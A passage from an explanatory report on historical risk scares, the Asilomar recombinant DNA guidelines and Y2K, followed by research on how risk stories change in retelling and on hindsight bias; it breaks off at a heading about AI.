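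Many of the scientists wanted guidelines partly to keep the government from passing laws. Maxine Singer, another of the organisers, wrote in 1976 that they were all trying to stop any interest in legislation, because a law would be inflexible. Members of Congress proposed several bills the following year, but none became law. Berg believed that the prospect of commercial products made people lose interest in a ban.

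The NIH then relaxed the guidelines as experience built up. By 1995, most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and good high schools were teaching some of them. By 2010, the NIH had revised the guidelines nearly 30 times. Berg told Grace that the rules had "withered away" except for some extreme possibilities. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, told her that every experiment still needed approval. Grace mostly agreed with Berg and found that by 2015 the guidelines placed few constraints on the research.

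### The pause in Cambridge, Massachusetts

In early 1976 Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory in Cambridge. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), the university advertised a public meeting in the classified pages of a local newspaper, but the notice did not mention recombinant DNA. In June another newspaper ran a cover story called "Biohazards at Harvard", and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called hearings. Vellucci enjoyed fighting Harvard and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. In a press release quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, he warned of "a creation that slips beyond control".

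The mayor also asked, on behalf of the people who lived nearby, why the laboratory should be in one of the most densely populated cities in the country, and he worried about what would go down its drains. The council imposed a three-month moratorium and set up a board of citizens to study the risks. The board included clerical workers, physicians, a former mayor and neighbourhood leaders.

The board reported in January 1977 that the research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some extra restrictions and health checks for laboratory workers. The council wrote the board's recommendations into law and banned P4 work altogether. Laypeople therefore settled on rules slightly stricter than the scientists' own.

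Local biologists resented the delay. Baltimore, who worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), complained to its provost that Cambridge forbade research that the NIH allowed. "We need to be cloning now," he wrote. Some Harvard biologists had to borrow space in other laboratories. The chemist Walter Gilbert took his gene-cloning experiments to Porton Down, the British centre for research on biological warfare.

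### Why companies came to want the rules

Gilbert was also a founder of Biogen, one of the first biotechnology companies. When Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, one of its investors warned that Cambridge's rules would limit it. But its scientific advisers wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and an executive reported that the battle in Cambridge was over, while the outcome in the surrounding towns was still uncertain. Cambridge then turned out to have accidentally repealed its rules in 1978. Biogen helped the city write new ones rather than take advantage of the lapse, and the council passed them in 1981.

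Another company, the Genetics Institute, first tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules on recombinant DNA research. There, 200 residents came to a meeting about the laboratory, and the city considered banning the research. The company then opened in Boston, after hearings that drew hundreds of residents, but it had no room to expand and moved to Cambridge in 1982. Before the vote on its new site, Vellucci told its chief executive in private that he wanted the company but would "roast" him in public.

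Biogen also had trouble that year, when a technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink. The company's president sampled water from the sewers afterward, but Biogen still opened a larger plant in 1983.

Scheffler concludes that settled local rules helped the industry because they made laboratories easier to finance. A laboratory could cost four times as much as an ordinary office and was hard to use for anything else, so lenders worried that public opposition might close it. Financial institutions asked the Cambridge biohazards committee for proof that a company had its permits. An industry association began offering towns a model ordinance based on Cambridge's, and by 2024 ninety communities in the Boston area had rules on recombinant DNA.

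Biogen's internal documents are good evidence that the company valued predictable rules. But they do not show that the rules created the industry around Boston, since the scientists wanted to be near their universities anyway. Californian companies also grew quickly while trying to avoid local rules. Genentech, for example, chose an industrial part of South San Francisco because it feared demands for regulation elsewhere. The safer conclusion is that strict rules did not drive the industry away, and that settled rules were better for business than no rules once people were already frightened.

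### How dangerous did the scientists think it was?

Most of the scientists who called for the pause did not expect a disaster. Berg told Grace that his committee's members believed the experiments "probably had little or no risk", although none of them would have put the risk at zero. They warned of a small chance of something terrible, so the absence of a plague does not show they were wrong.

Scientists imagined many ways an altered microbe might do harm. *E. coli* might make botulinum toxin or pass on resistance to antibiotics. If it could digest cellulose, it might destroy the fiber in people's diets and cause more bowel disease. Allan Campbell, a biologist at Stanford, considered the possibility that genes for capturing nitrogen from the air would spread to new species and upset the chemical cycles life depends on. He thought a catastrophe extremely unlikely, but worried about it more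 than about a few thousand extra cancer deaths.

In a September 1974 letter to Berg, the Harvard bacteriologist Bernard Davis argued that the public was in no danger. He reasoned that bacteria must already exchange DNA with other organisms in nature, including in the human gut. If any of the new combinations had an advantage, it would already be widespread. A combination made in a laboratory should therefore die out, and only the people working with it might catch an infection. His premise gained support only later, when biologists learned that microbes take up foreign DNA all the time. His argument was also weaker for combinations that were unlikely to have occurred in nature.

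Self-interest also affected scientists' estimates of the risk. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that researchers tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were risky. Pollack, who had raised the first alarm, admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if the work had been his own.

Berg's view changed over time. In a television interview in March 1977, quoted by Distillations magazine, he said that speaking out had been right at the time, but that he didn't know what he would say "if I had to do it over again". Twenty-five years after Asilomar, he said "we overestimated the risks", but that caution had been sensible because the scientists had no data.

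Watson turned against the pause much sooner. He had signed the 1974 letter, but by the time of the meeting he opposed any regulation and heckled the speakers. He later called himself a jackass for signing, and a few years afterwards wrote an editorial called "Trying to Bury Asilomar". He objected to rules based on risks that nobody could quantify. Cohen similarly complained that the scientists' concerns were "coming out of thin air".

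By then Berg and Watson agreed that the danger had been small. They disagreed about what to do when nobody knows how large a danger is, and the later safety record doesn't resolve that disagreement. What to do depends partly on how much harm waiting does. Watson remembered a delay of about two years, much longer than the moratorium, because scientists also had to wait for the guidelines. Opponents of regulation pointed out that insulin made by bacteria might relieve a growing shortage. Human trials of this insulin began in 1980, and starting them earlier might have helped some patients.

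### Did the precautions prevent anything?

People cite Asilomar as a precedent for dealing with AI, so Grace investigated the standard story that scientists saw a danger coming and acted in time to reduce it. She used later histories and documents from the time, and interviewed Berg, Baltimore and Church. She also interviewed Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell about what makes early efforts against a risk look unpromising. MIRI, an AI safety institute, published the report and noted that nobody had separately vetted its conclusions. Berg and Baltimore were judging a meeting they had organised, though Grace also quotes its critics at length.

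Much of the story is accurate. Scientists did warn about their own work, and they kept to a moratorium that nobody could enforce. The risk was new and hard to assess. The rules also made laboratories safer in general. Many biochemists using the new technique had no training in handling microbes, and some sucked liquids into pipettes by mouth or poured live cultures down the sink.

The scientists did not show the foresight claimed for them. They were responding to experiments they could already do, and Baltimore said they gave little thought to dangers five or more years away. He didn't know of anyone who had predicted the technique itself. The dangers the scientists feared also turned out to be almost nonexistent.

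Grace then asked whether the precautions would have worked if the danger had been real, and found that this depends on the kind of danger. Suppose an organism escapes about once a month, and better procedures halve the chance of an outbreak. If the organism causes only a brief stomach ache, the precautions halve the harm. But if a single outbreak would destroy civilisation, they delay it by only about a month.

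Biological containment was also weaker than its designers believed. They had disabled *E. coli* by removing a gene, so that the bacteria needed a nutrient supplied in the laboratory and should have starved elsewhere. Church and his colleagues later broke open wild *E. coli* and found that the disabled bacteria could live on the contents. Ordinary *E. coli* in sewers or the gut might therefore have fed them.

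Nobody can know for certain whether the precautions prevented a disaster, because the feared organisms never appeared, with or without strict containment. The best evidence comes from the years after the NIH relaxed its rules. By 2004, according to Berg, scientists had done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. This suggests that the strict precautions were not what had prevented a disaster, since most of them had been lifted. Observer selection hardly affects this evidence, because most of the epidemics people feared would have left plenty of survivors to record them.

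For ordinary experiments, the scare was very probably a false alarm, though a reasonable one given how little biologists knew. The evidence for this is weaker for the most dangerous experiments, because the NIH kept stricter rules for those and nobody tested what would have happened without them. An accident with an engineered microbe is unlikely but possible. Church told Grace about scientists who added an immune-system gene to mousepox, expecting a milder virus, and produced a deadlier one.

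## Was Y2K a false alarm?

Y2K was partly a false alarm and partly an averted disaster. The fault was real, and repairing it almost certainly saved many large organisations from serious trouble. But the collapse of civilisation that some predicted was never likely, and some of the money went on equipment that had nothing wrong with it. Unlike the biologists at Asilomar, who had no data on the danger they feared, engineers could set a computer's clock forward to 2000 and see what happened. Even so, people still argue about how much the repairs achieved, because countries and small firms that did little to prepare seemed to come through about as well as those that spent heavily.

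### How two-digit years became standard

A computer that stores years as two digits calculates correctly as long as every date falls in the same century. Consider a credit card that expires in 2000. If its owner uses it in 1998, it has two years left:

2000 − 1998 = 2

With two-digit years, the calculation becomes

00 − 98 = −98

Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who led Y2K work internationally for the consulting firm Deloitte, reports in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) that 10% of the machines that read Visa cards could not handle cards expiring after 1999. A machine that read the expiry year as a century too early could reject a valid card because it appeared to have expired 98 years ago. Thomas reports that Visa asked banks to stop issuing cards with these expiry dates for a while.

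Other programs also failed when 2000 arrived. Payroll software at the German Opera in Berlin calculated the age of a child born in 1995 as 95 and withheld the parents' family allowance. An automated radio station in New Zealand kept replaying the 11 p.m. news from New Year's Eve as the most recent, because 99 is larger than 00. Some programmers had also forgotten that 2000 was a leap year. Years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400.

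Programmers began storing years as two digits in the 1950s and 1960s to save space on punched cards, which had only 80 columns. Alan Greenspan, who ran America's central bank in the 1990s, had written such programs himself. According to Thomas, he reportedly told Congress in 1998 that "it never entered our minds" that they would last more than a few years.

Official standards then made the habit harder to drop. The historian Zachary Loeb points to a federal standard of 1968, which set out dates as six digits, and a national standard of 1971, which let users shorten the year. Both had qualifications, and the federal standard, for example, allowed four-digit years for data covering more than one century. But organisations used these standards to exchange data, so a company switching to four digits had to change its old files and agree the change with everyone it shared data with.

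The computer scientist Robert Bemer published the first known warning in 1971, in an article about the new standards. He wrote that anyone using two-digit years should exercise "extreme caution". In 1979 he was more specific, warning that a program might "fail from ambiguity in the year 2000". Both warnings were accurate and undramatic, and they had little effect. Most people in the computer industry did not start working seriously on the problem until about 1993.

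### What officials said and what the press said

Officials were much more worried in 1998 than at the end of 1999. In March 1998, the GAO, Congress's auditor, concluded in *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* that the government would not fix all its most important systems in time. That June, Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate's special committee on Y2K, said he did not know whether to expect "a bump in the road" or a major worldwide recession, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*.

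By early 1999 his committee thought that talk of the death of civilisation was "greatly exaggerated", but it still called the problem "very real" (Baptist Press, *Y2K ‘very real,’ more effort needed to avert disruptions*). *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, published by government economists in November 1999, correctly predicted no more than "a transient effect" on American growth (Brown and Campbell, 1999).

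The press became more dramatic over the same period. *What to Know About the Real Y2K Problem Before You Watch Y2K* (Loeb, 2024) describes Time's January 1999 cover, which showed computers raining from the sky under the words "The End of the World!?!" The article inside paid more attention to people preparing for the worst than to people fixing the computers. In October, *The Simpsons* put Homer in charge of preparing a nuclear power plant for Y2K, and a television film that year showed planes falling from the sky. Meanwhile, most experts expected disruption no worse than a winter storm.

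The contrast between sober experts and excitable journalists is mostly fair, but some of the alarm came from experts. KQED quotes an August 1998 Wired article about programmers who expected the electricity grid to fail and shops to run out of food within days. Trade magazines used words like "doomsday" to get managers' attention, and Loeb regards this language as a call to action. Thomas agrees that people exaggerated the threat, partly to sell equipment and services and partly to get the work done.

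Soon after 1 January 2000, John Koskinen, who coordinated the American government's response, said experts had convinced him two years earlier that, without further work, "the world as we knew it would end" (quoted by the economist John Quiggin in *The Y2K scare*, 2005).

Officials were also too gloomy about other countries. In November 1999 a semi-official British body advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. The American and Australian governments announced plans to withdraw non-essential embassy staff from some countries they thought unprepared.

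### The repairs and what they cost

Programmers could repair an old system by expanding every year to four digits, which solved the problem for good but meant changing the stored data and every connected system. A cheaper method, windowing, kept the two-digit years and added a rule for reading them, such as treating 00–19 as 2000–2019 and 20–99 as 1920–1999. This only postponed the fault, in this example until 2020. Many organisations replaced the whole system instead, which suppliers often recommended because it earned them more profit.

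Finding the faults was also a huge job, because few organisations had good records of their own software. Thomas once addressed 60 IT directors from one large group of companies, and none was confident they could rebuild their key systems without introducing errors. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. Deloitte hired an aircraft hangar to hold all the consultants doing the work for General Motors in Europe.

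Y2K repairs became much cheaper over time. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national efforts under the United Nations, reported that in 1996 people expected to pay $1 to $2 per line of code. Automated tools later cut this to a few cents. Repairing a program of 500,000 lines would have cost $500,000 to $1 million at the early price, but about $15,000 at three cents a line.

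Nobody knows what the whole effort cost. Writers often give a worldwide figure of about $300 billion, as The Conversation does without naming a source. The closest estimate from the time is $320 billion, from the research firm International Data Corporation (IDC). The Senate's special committee cited it in a footnote to its final report, along with several other estimates that are not very consistent with each other.

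| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| White House budget office | American federal government | $8.34 billion |
| Commerce Department | American government and business | About $100 billion |
| IDC | United States | $134 billion |
| Gartner, a consulting firm | United States | $150–225 billion |
| International Y2K Cooperation Center | Private organisations worldwide | $200 billion |
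| IDC | Worldwide | $320 billion |
| A Newsweek journalist | Worldwide | $500 billion |

Gartner's upper figure for the United States alone is higher than the Center's figure for private spending in the whole world. The estimates differ partly because nobody had agreed on a method. Many organisations counted their lines of code and allowed a dollar for each. Companies also replaced old machines they would soon have replaced anyway, and it is unclear how much of that spending should count towards the total. Thomas calls the usual range of $300–500 billion "not well evidenced", although he thinks the money was well spent.

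### What failed before and after midnight

Tests found faults that would have caused real trouble. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at one of its car plants forward to 31 December 1999, and the security system would not let anyone in or out. A Swedish nuclear operator ran the same test in 1998 and its reactor shut down. The British Ministry of Defence found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. The US Coast Guard found errors that would have caused ships to lose control of their steering.

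These were the most striking results, so they don't show how common such faults were. The food company Kraft tested 832 of the small computers that control its production lines. About 10% of them used dates, and 4% of those, or about three computers, had a fault. Kraft still had to find them, because it could not sell food from a line that might have undercooked it.

Forecasts for embedded chips, the processors built into lifts, pumps and other equipment, changed even more. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, records that in late 1998 and early 1999 experts expected 2–3% of these chips to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests suggested 0.001%. There were roughly 7 billion embedded systems in the world in 1996, according to a British government report that Thomas cites. For that many devices, the early forecast implied at least 140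 million failures and the later one about 70,000.

The Senate committee counted hundreds of problems that occurred after midnight, none of which caused serious disruption. A bank fault caused a one-day delay in $50 million of payments from Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. At a racetrack in Delaware, 800 slot machines stopped working. An American military system for processing satellite intelligence failed for about two and a half hours because of a mistake in the Y2K repairs. The committee gathered its examples from news services and other sources it considered reliable, but could not verify each one or be certain that Y2K had caused it.

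Thomas's list needs similar caution. It includes 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States. At seven American plants, the Senate committee listed only minor faults outside the safety systems, and at two Spanish plants, only trouble with non-critical computers. The most serious case it listed was a Ukrainian plant that lost 45% of its output. Thomas's figure may include reactors that had a fault but kept running.

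The most harmful failure Thomas describes went unnoticed for months. From January 2000, software used by nine British hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women in tests for Down's syndrome. More than 150 women received wrong results, and some at high risk were told they needed no further tests. The error was discovered only after a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusually high number of babies with the condition.

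### The places that did little

Quiggin, who works at the University of Queensland, argued in 1999 that Y2K would cause little trouble. He accepted that a few essential systems needed repair in advance. For everything else he recommended "fix on failure", which means repairing faults only after they appear, as organisations do with most software errors.

Quiggin's best evidence comes from places that prepared late or not at all. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Small firms and schools in many countries had done nothing. If the danger had been as great as experts claimed, these places should have suffered far more than America or Britain. They had few problems, and people quickly fixed most of them. In a later blog post, *The AI boom in electricity demand*, Quiggin (writing as John Q, 2024) adds that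 Russia spent only $200 million and "had no problems".

Quiggin also argued that the evidence was available before 1 January 2000. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their accounting programs had to handle the new dates early. Gartner had predicted that 35% of all failures would come in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Nobody reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, so the same ratio implied none in 2000. He thought embedded chips were even less of a worry, because a device that depended on the correct date would already have failed whenever someone changed its battery.

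Quiggin argues that sensible people still spent so much because they wanted to avoid blame. Managers who waited might have been sued if anything broke, while those who checked every machine risked almost nothing, since people would credit the checks if nothing went wrong. This pressure was strongest in America and other English-speaking countries, where negligence lawsuits are common, and those countries spent the most.

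Some of this goes too far. The accounting programs that encountered the new dates early were a poor guide to machines that use only the current date, which would not fail until midnight on New Year's Eve. A date error had also shut down a factory before, although Quiggin took the lack of publicity about earlier leap years as a sign that such errors were always minor. On the last day of 1996, a leap year, the control system at an aluminium plant calculated 366 − 366 and could not handle the result, zero. The plant shut down and its equipment was damaged.

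The unprepared countries also had more problems than Quiggin suggests. In Italy, courthouse systems failed in Naples and Venice, and a court in Bari lost its 1999 data. In the Russian far east, 8,900 people lost their heating when a boiler pump failed. In South Korea, often mentioned alongside Italy and Russia, about 900 families lost their heating, and a court summoned 170 people to appear on 4 January 1900. But none of this was a national emergency, and America and Britain had similar problems after years of work. Quiggin's central observation therefore stands, and anyone who thinks the repairs were necessary has to explain it.

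### Why the unprepared may have escaped

Thomas's main answer is that the late starters benefited from other people's work. Once a software company had fixed a product, every customer could install the fix, including those who had never heard of the problem. By 1999 engineers also knew which kinds of equipment to worry about. The International Y2K Cooperation Center reported that serious risks turned out to be "confined to a small number of situations", so the late starters could go straight to those.

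Quiggin replies that if countries could wait and borrow the solutions, Australia should have done so too. That is a good argument for one medium-sized country, but not every country could have waited, because somebody had to write the corrections and test the equipment first. Italy's experience shows only how an unprepared country fared when most large companies had made repairs. If nobody had made them, banks and governments everywhere would have been competing for the same programmers in the same week.

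Another reply is that these countries depended less on computers. The Senate committee observed that companies in some of them could switch to manual operation, and that many kept extra staff on duty overnight. This may explain much of Russia's experience, but Quiggin points out that it is less convincing for Italy, a rich country full of computers. He adds that older systems were the most likely to contain the fault, so one might have expected less advanced countries to have more trouble.

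IDC estimated that Italy spent $2.5 billion on Y2K in 1999, compared with $34 billion in the United States. For lack of better data, the International Y2K Cooperation Center compared countries by their number of telephone lines. On that measure, Italy spent $97 per line that year, about half the American figure. The Commerce Department estimated that the whole American effort, including earlier years, cost $100 billion, or about $580 per line. If Italy spent little before 1999, it got through Y2K for about a sixth of the American cost per line. This is evidence that cheaper, later repairs could have been enough, but not that repairs were unnecessary.

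The Senate committee also thought that outsiders had overlooked a lot of the work done in the last two months of 1999. Multinational companies repaired their foreign sites and pressed local suppliers to do the same. Some organisations set their computers' clocks back, which postponed the fault without repairing it.

Finally, many failures never became public. On the official international website, 32 countries reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported incidents in many of those countries. In Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, Senator Bennett says that many people abroad were embarrassed. Surveys before 2000 found that more than 70% of American companies had already had Y2K faults, and the public noticed almost none of them.

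This last reply supports Quiggin at least as much as his opponents. A company can hide a faulty invoice, but no country could have hidden a long power cut in a major city. Koskinen's own council concluded that most Y2K faults could be fixed "without people being inconvenienced", and Quiggin quotes this as proof that fix on failure worked. It did work for most small firms, but it is a poor method for errors that nobody notices, such as the wrong Down's syndrome test results.

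### Three different claims in the word "hoax"

People who call Y2K a hoax may mean that there was no fault, that the fault was never going to cause a catastrophe, or that organisations spent too much on it. The evidence differs for each claim.

The Y2K fault was real. Engineers reproduced it in tests, and it caused failures before, during and after the new year. When Quiggin wrote in 2024 that the panic was "obviously false", several programmers replied with examples from their own work. One, posting as ozajh, described an organisation that stored years as a single digit and had significant problems on 1 January 1990, when 9 became 0. It then spent years preparing for 2000 and still had faults that took up to a few days to fix. Quiggin conceded that he should probably have left Y2K out of the article.

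Whether Y2K threatened a catastrophe depends on what counts as one. The evidence is strongly against the idea that it could have ended civilisation. Very few embedded chips had the fault, and Thomas accepts that computer systems turned out to depend on one another less than experts had feared, so one failure was less likely to cause others. But many large organisations would probably have had serious trouble if they hadn't repaired their systems. A government that cannot calculate pensions for millions of people, even for a few weeks, has a much bigger problem than a shop that must write receipts by hand for a day.

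Thomas and Quiggin disagree less about Y2K than their conclusions suggest. In the comments on his blog post *Y2K*, written 25 years after the event, Quiggin agrees that for programmers in big organisations with essential date-dependent systems, Y2K was "a big deal" and the repairs succeeded. Both men had a reason to defend their earlier positions, since Thomas had run a large repair business and Quiggin had publicly predicted that little would happen. Their agreement about essential systems is therefore better evidence than either man's overall verdict.

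Organisations probably spent too much, though nobody can say by how much. Thomas reports that some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew contained no clock, so that customers would buy new models. Quiggin sat on the board of a government body whose instructions included checking the microwave ovens. But some of the spending had lasting benefits. Many organisations made their first full list of the systems they owned and replaced some that were overdue for replacement.

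The Senate committee judged that the effort was "justified", but it relied on what witnesses and researchers had told it in 1998 and early 1999. That evidence supports the view that the spending was reasonable at the time, but does not show that all of it was needed. The committee was also assessing a campaign it had helped to lead. Quiggin complains that no government carried out a proper study afterwards. Australia's effort cost an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars, and the official account of it was 17 pages long.

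Quiggin's proposal, to repair essential systems thoroughly and watch the rest, looks like the best policy in hindsight. It was harder to follow in 1998, when nobody knew which machines would fail. Kraft had to test hundreds of controllers to find the three faulty ones. Quiggin thinks the evidence was decisive by the middle of 1999, but the much lower forecast for embedded chips came only in the last months of that year, after organisations had spent most of the money.

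### How Y2K became a joke

By 6 January 2000, some people were already saying that the bug had never existed and that computer consultants had invented the scare. Rankin (2000) answered them that day in the column *Rankin On Thursday*.

Loeb argues that the Y2K effort came to look foolish because it succeeded. In an interview published as KSJD's *Y2K looking back on the bug that wasn't* (2024), he says that if people do what is needed to deal with a crisis, others will often "remember it as being a joke". This effect is known as the preparedness paradox. His doctoral thesis, *Approaching Midnight* (2023), criticises the "condescension of hindsight" that reduces Y2K to a panic about technology.

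Loeb also blames selective quotation. The wildest predictions are the easiest to remember, so people compare what happened with the Time cover rather than with the experts' forecast of disruption like a winter storm. Judged against the cover, Y2K was a ridiculous failure of prediction, even though the experts were about right. The 2024 comedy film *Y2K* goes further, and in it teenagers fight a robot uprising. Loeb suspects that audiences enjoy such stories partly because they want reassurance that the computers they rely on now will keep working.

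Loeb's account fits the experience of people who worked on large systems, but many others had good reason to feel misled. Consultants told small business owners to pay for repairs or risk ruin, but those who ignored the advice usually had little trouble, so for them Y2K was a false alarm. Quiggin adds that almost nobody in government had opposed the spending, so nobody had much interest in finding out whether it was worthwhile.

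Many of the failures people heard about were funny, which also helped make Y2K look like a false alarm. A video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250 because its computer recorded a film as 100 years overdue. The wrong Down's syndrome results became known only months later, when many people already saw Y2K as a joke.

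## How do such stories change in retelling, and do they sway judgement?

When people pass on information about a risk by word of mouth, most of the details disappear within a few conversations, and tellers tend to shift the message a little toward their own view. Stories about the past can also sway judgement, but in most experiments the effect is small. There is stronger evidence that knowing how events turned out makes the outcome seem more predictable than it was. Almost everyone who hears about Trinity or Y2K already knows that no disaster followed, so this bias is hard to avoid. Most of the evidence comes from students and people recruited online, so it is a better guide to how audiences react than to how experts argue.

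### What people lose and add when they pass on a risk

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett described the classic experiments on retelling in his book *Remembering* (1932). One person read a story and wrote it down from memory, then the next person did the same with that version, and so on. British participants gradually changed a Native American story to fit their own culture, for example by turning canoes into boats. Bartlett published many of these versions but no statistics, so his work shows how a story can change but doesn't measure how much a typical story changes.

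Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, adapted this method to measure how information about a risk changes. They ran 15 chains of about ten people each. The subject was triclosan, a controversial antibacterial chemical that only one participant had heard of. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six press articles with different views of it, then discussed it with the second person, who talked to the third, and so on. The researchers recorded the conversations and listed 61 separate points that came up, such as a side effect in mice or a personal anecdote.

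In the chain of conversations described most fully, the first conversation contained 30 points. Thirteen of them reached the second conversation and three reached the last, all in distorted form. People along the way added seven new points, two of which also reached the last conversation.

All kinds of detail disappeared at similar rates, including side effects, anecdotes and facts about where triclosan occurs. Losses were heavier at the start of the chain, then settled at about a fifth of the remaining points at each step. At that rate, only a third of the points left would survive another five steps. The chains also became less alike. On average, 53% of the points in one chain were missing from another in the first conversations, and 87% were missing by the tenth. One chain came to focus on Greenpeace protests and another on breast-feeding. The changing Compton figure looks like a similar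 process in print, although writers, unlike the people in these chains, can check a number against its source.

The general attitude survived retelling better than the facts did. Statements against triclosan survived more often than statements in its favour, and people who considered it dangerous were more likely to drop the favourable ones. But the correlation between a speaker's opinion and the slant they added was only 0.25, so opinion accounted for about 6% of the variation in slant. Speakers also gave their opinion after the conversations, so what they had just heard and said may have influenced it.

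Listeners then moved toward the slant of what they heard. Moussaïd and his co-authors described this with a simple formula:

new concern = old concern + 0.45 × (share of negative statements − old concern)

Concern runs from 0 to 1, and the share of negative statements is calculated without neutral ones. A listener whose concern is 0.4 and who hears a message that is 80% negative would move to 0.58. In simulations of long chains using a similar formula, a balanced message became alarming among people who were initially worried and reassuring among those who were not. This could help explain how people who fear AI and people who doubt the danger come to tell different versions of the same story, but the real chains were too short and too varied to confirm the simulated result.

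In *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, Popovic, Bentele and colleagues (2020) repeated one step of the retelling chain with 146 people. They asked participants how worried they were about triclosan before showing them the articles, so the articles could not have affected the answers. People who were more worried at the start again wrote more negative messages, with a correlation of 0.29. Two of the original researchers took part, so the replication was not fully independent.

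However, the messages were not much more alarming overall than the articles. Half the participants first did a stressful task, giving a speech and doing mental arithmetic in front of an audience. Among the others, negative statements rose from 36% of the articles to 43% of the messages, but positive ones also rose, from 9% to 13%. They mostly left out neutral material. The stressed participants wrote less negative messages than the others, so even ordinary fear does not always lead people to make a story more alarming.

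Good news can also travel faster than bad news. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments*, people in a network could send each other safe or danger signals, while one of them might know whether a "disaster" was coming. Safe signals spread faster, so false reassurance spread faster than true warnings. *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* found that this changed with experience: when a disaster was coming, false reassurance spread further in the first round, but warnings spread further in later rounds. Retelling therefore has no fixed tendency to exaggerate danger, and a retold scare can just as easily leave out why people were worried.

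### The effect of knowing the ending

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published experiments in which people read about little-known events, such as a war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some participants estimated the chances of four possible endings without knowing which had happened. Fischhoff first told the others the ending, though he gave some of them a false one. The first group gave a British victory about a one-in-three chance, while people who believed the British had won put the chance at well over half. Being told an ending also changed which facts in the description people thought mattered.

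In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have done without knowing the ending. They overestimated what they would have known and what other people had known. Fischhoff and Beyth likewise reported that people generally couldn't tell how much knowing the outcome had changed their judgement. Psychologists have reproduced this hindsight bias many times since, and it is the best-established finding described here.

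Because of hindsight bias, people who know that the first atomic test in 1945 did not ignite the atmosphere are likely to overestimate how obvious this was beforehand. The same bias makes it easy to remember Y2K as a problem that was never going to matter. But a biased judgement can still be correct. The atmosphere could not have ignited, and hindsight misleads us only about how sure the physicists could have been at the time.

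In 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied a related mistake, treating a lucky escape as proof of safety. Participants judged the manager of a spacecraft project, who made the same decisions in every version of the story. They rated the manager about as highly when the mission escaped failure by luck as when it simply succeeded, and lower when it failed. In another task, people decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a storm. Those who learned that it had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive on, although everyone had the same figures for the chance of damage.

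The mistake is clear in the rover task because the participants knew the odds, so the earlier escapes gave them no new information. People seldom know the odds of real dangers. If nobody knows how dangerous a storm is, ten safe crossings are some evidence that it is not very dangerous. The experiment supports a warning against relying too heavily on a safe record, but it does not show that finding such a record reassuring is always irrational.

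### Munich, Vietnam and Iran

A resemblance to a past event can affect what people recommend even if it has no bearing on the decision. In *Seeing the past in the present*, Gilovich (1981) gave students an imaginary crisis in which a large country threatened a small democracy, and asked what the United States should do. Some versions included details, such as refugees escaping in railway boxcars, that recalled the 1930s, when Britain and France gave way to Hitler at Munich. Others recalled the Vietnam War, with refugees escaping in small boats. Students who read the 1930s version recommended a more forceful response.

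This is the result most often cited for the power of historical analogies, but the students were judging a country that didn't exist, so they had little else to go on. Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022), in *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*, tested whether analogies also sway judgements about a real situation. Participants read one of two "lessons" about the Second World War, either that harsh treatment of Germany at Versailles in 1919 had helped cause it or that leniency at Munich in 1938 had. They then read an invented news article that described American policy in the nuclear talks with Iran as either uncompromising or conciliatory, and predicted what Iran would do.

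If the lessons influenced people's predictions, those predictions should have been more pessimistic whenever American policy matched the mistake they had just read about. The table gives the average predictions from the first two studies on a scale from −100 to 100, where higher numbers mean more optimism.

| Lesson | American policy in the article | Does the policy repeat the mistake? | 132 students, mostly Belgian | 392 British adults |
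|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harshness at Versailles led to war | Uncompromising | Yes | −12 | 15 |
| Harshness at Versailles led to war | Conciliatory | No | 8 | 21 |
| Leniency at Munich led to war | Conciliatory | Yes | −12 | 14 |
| Leniency at Munich led to war | Uncompromising | No | −8 | 7 |

Among the students, those who saw the mistake repeated were about 12 points gloomier on average. In the larger British study, which repeated the first study almost exactly, the difference was close to zero. Two more studies used Italy's part in the fight against Islamic State and the referendum in Catalonia. Across all four, the average effect was 0.08 standard deviations, or about a twelfth of the usual spread in people's answers. The effect was about three times as large among people who knew relatively little about the current situation.

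Analogies were more persuasive in *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024), which reports three experiments with 4,444 Americans. Participants read about a foreign policy crisis in which a president sometimes justified a decision by comparing it with a past event. The share who thought the president had chosen the best strategy was 7.4 percentage points higher with an analogy than without one. The analogy also worked better than an appeal to the president's gut feeling, but other reasoned justifications, such as expert advice, worked just as well. People may therefore have been responding to the president giving a reason, rather than to the history itself.

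Blair and his co-authors acknowledge that most earlier experiments found weak effects or none. They also describe a study from Chile in which comparing police brutality with repression under the dictator Augusto Pinochet increased support for police reform only among people who already leaned that way. If stories about past scares work like this, they would strengthen the views of people on each side of the AI debate without persuading many to change sides.

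### What happens when the subject is AI

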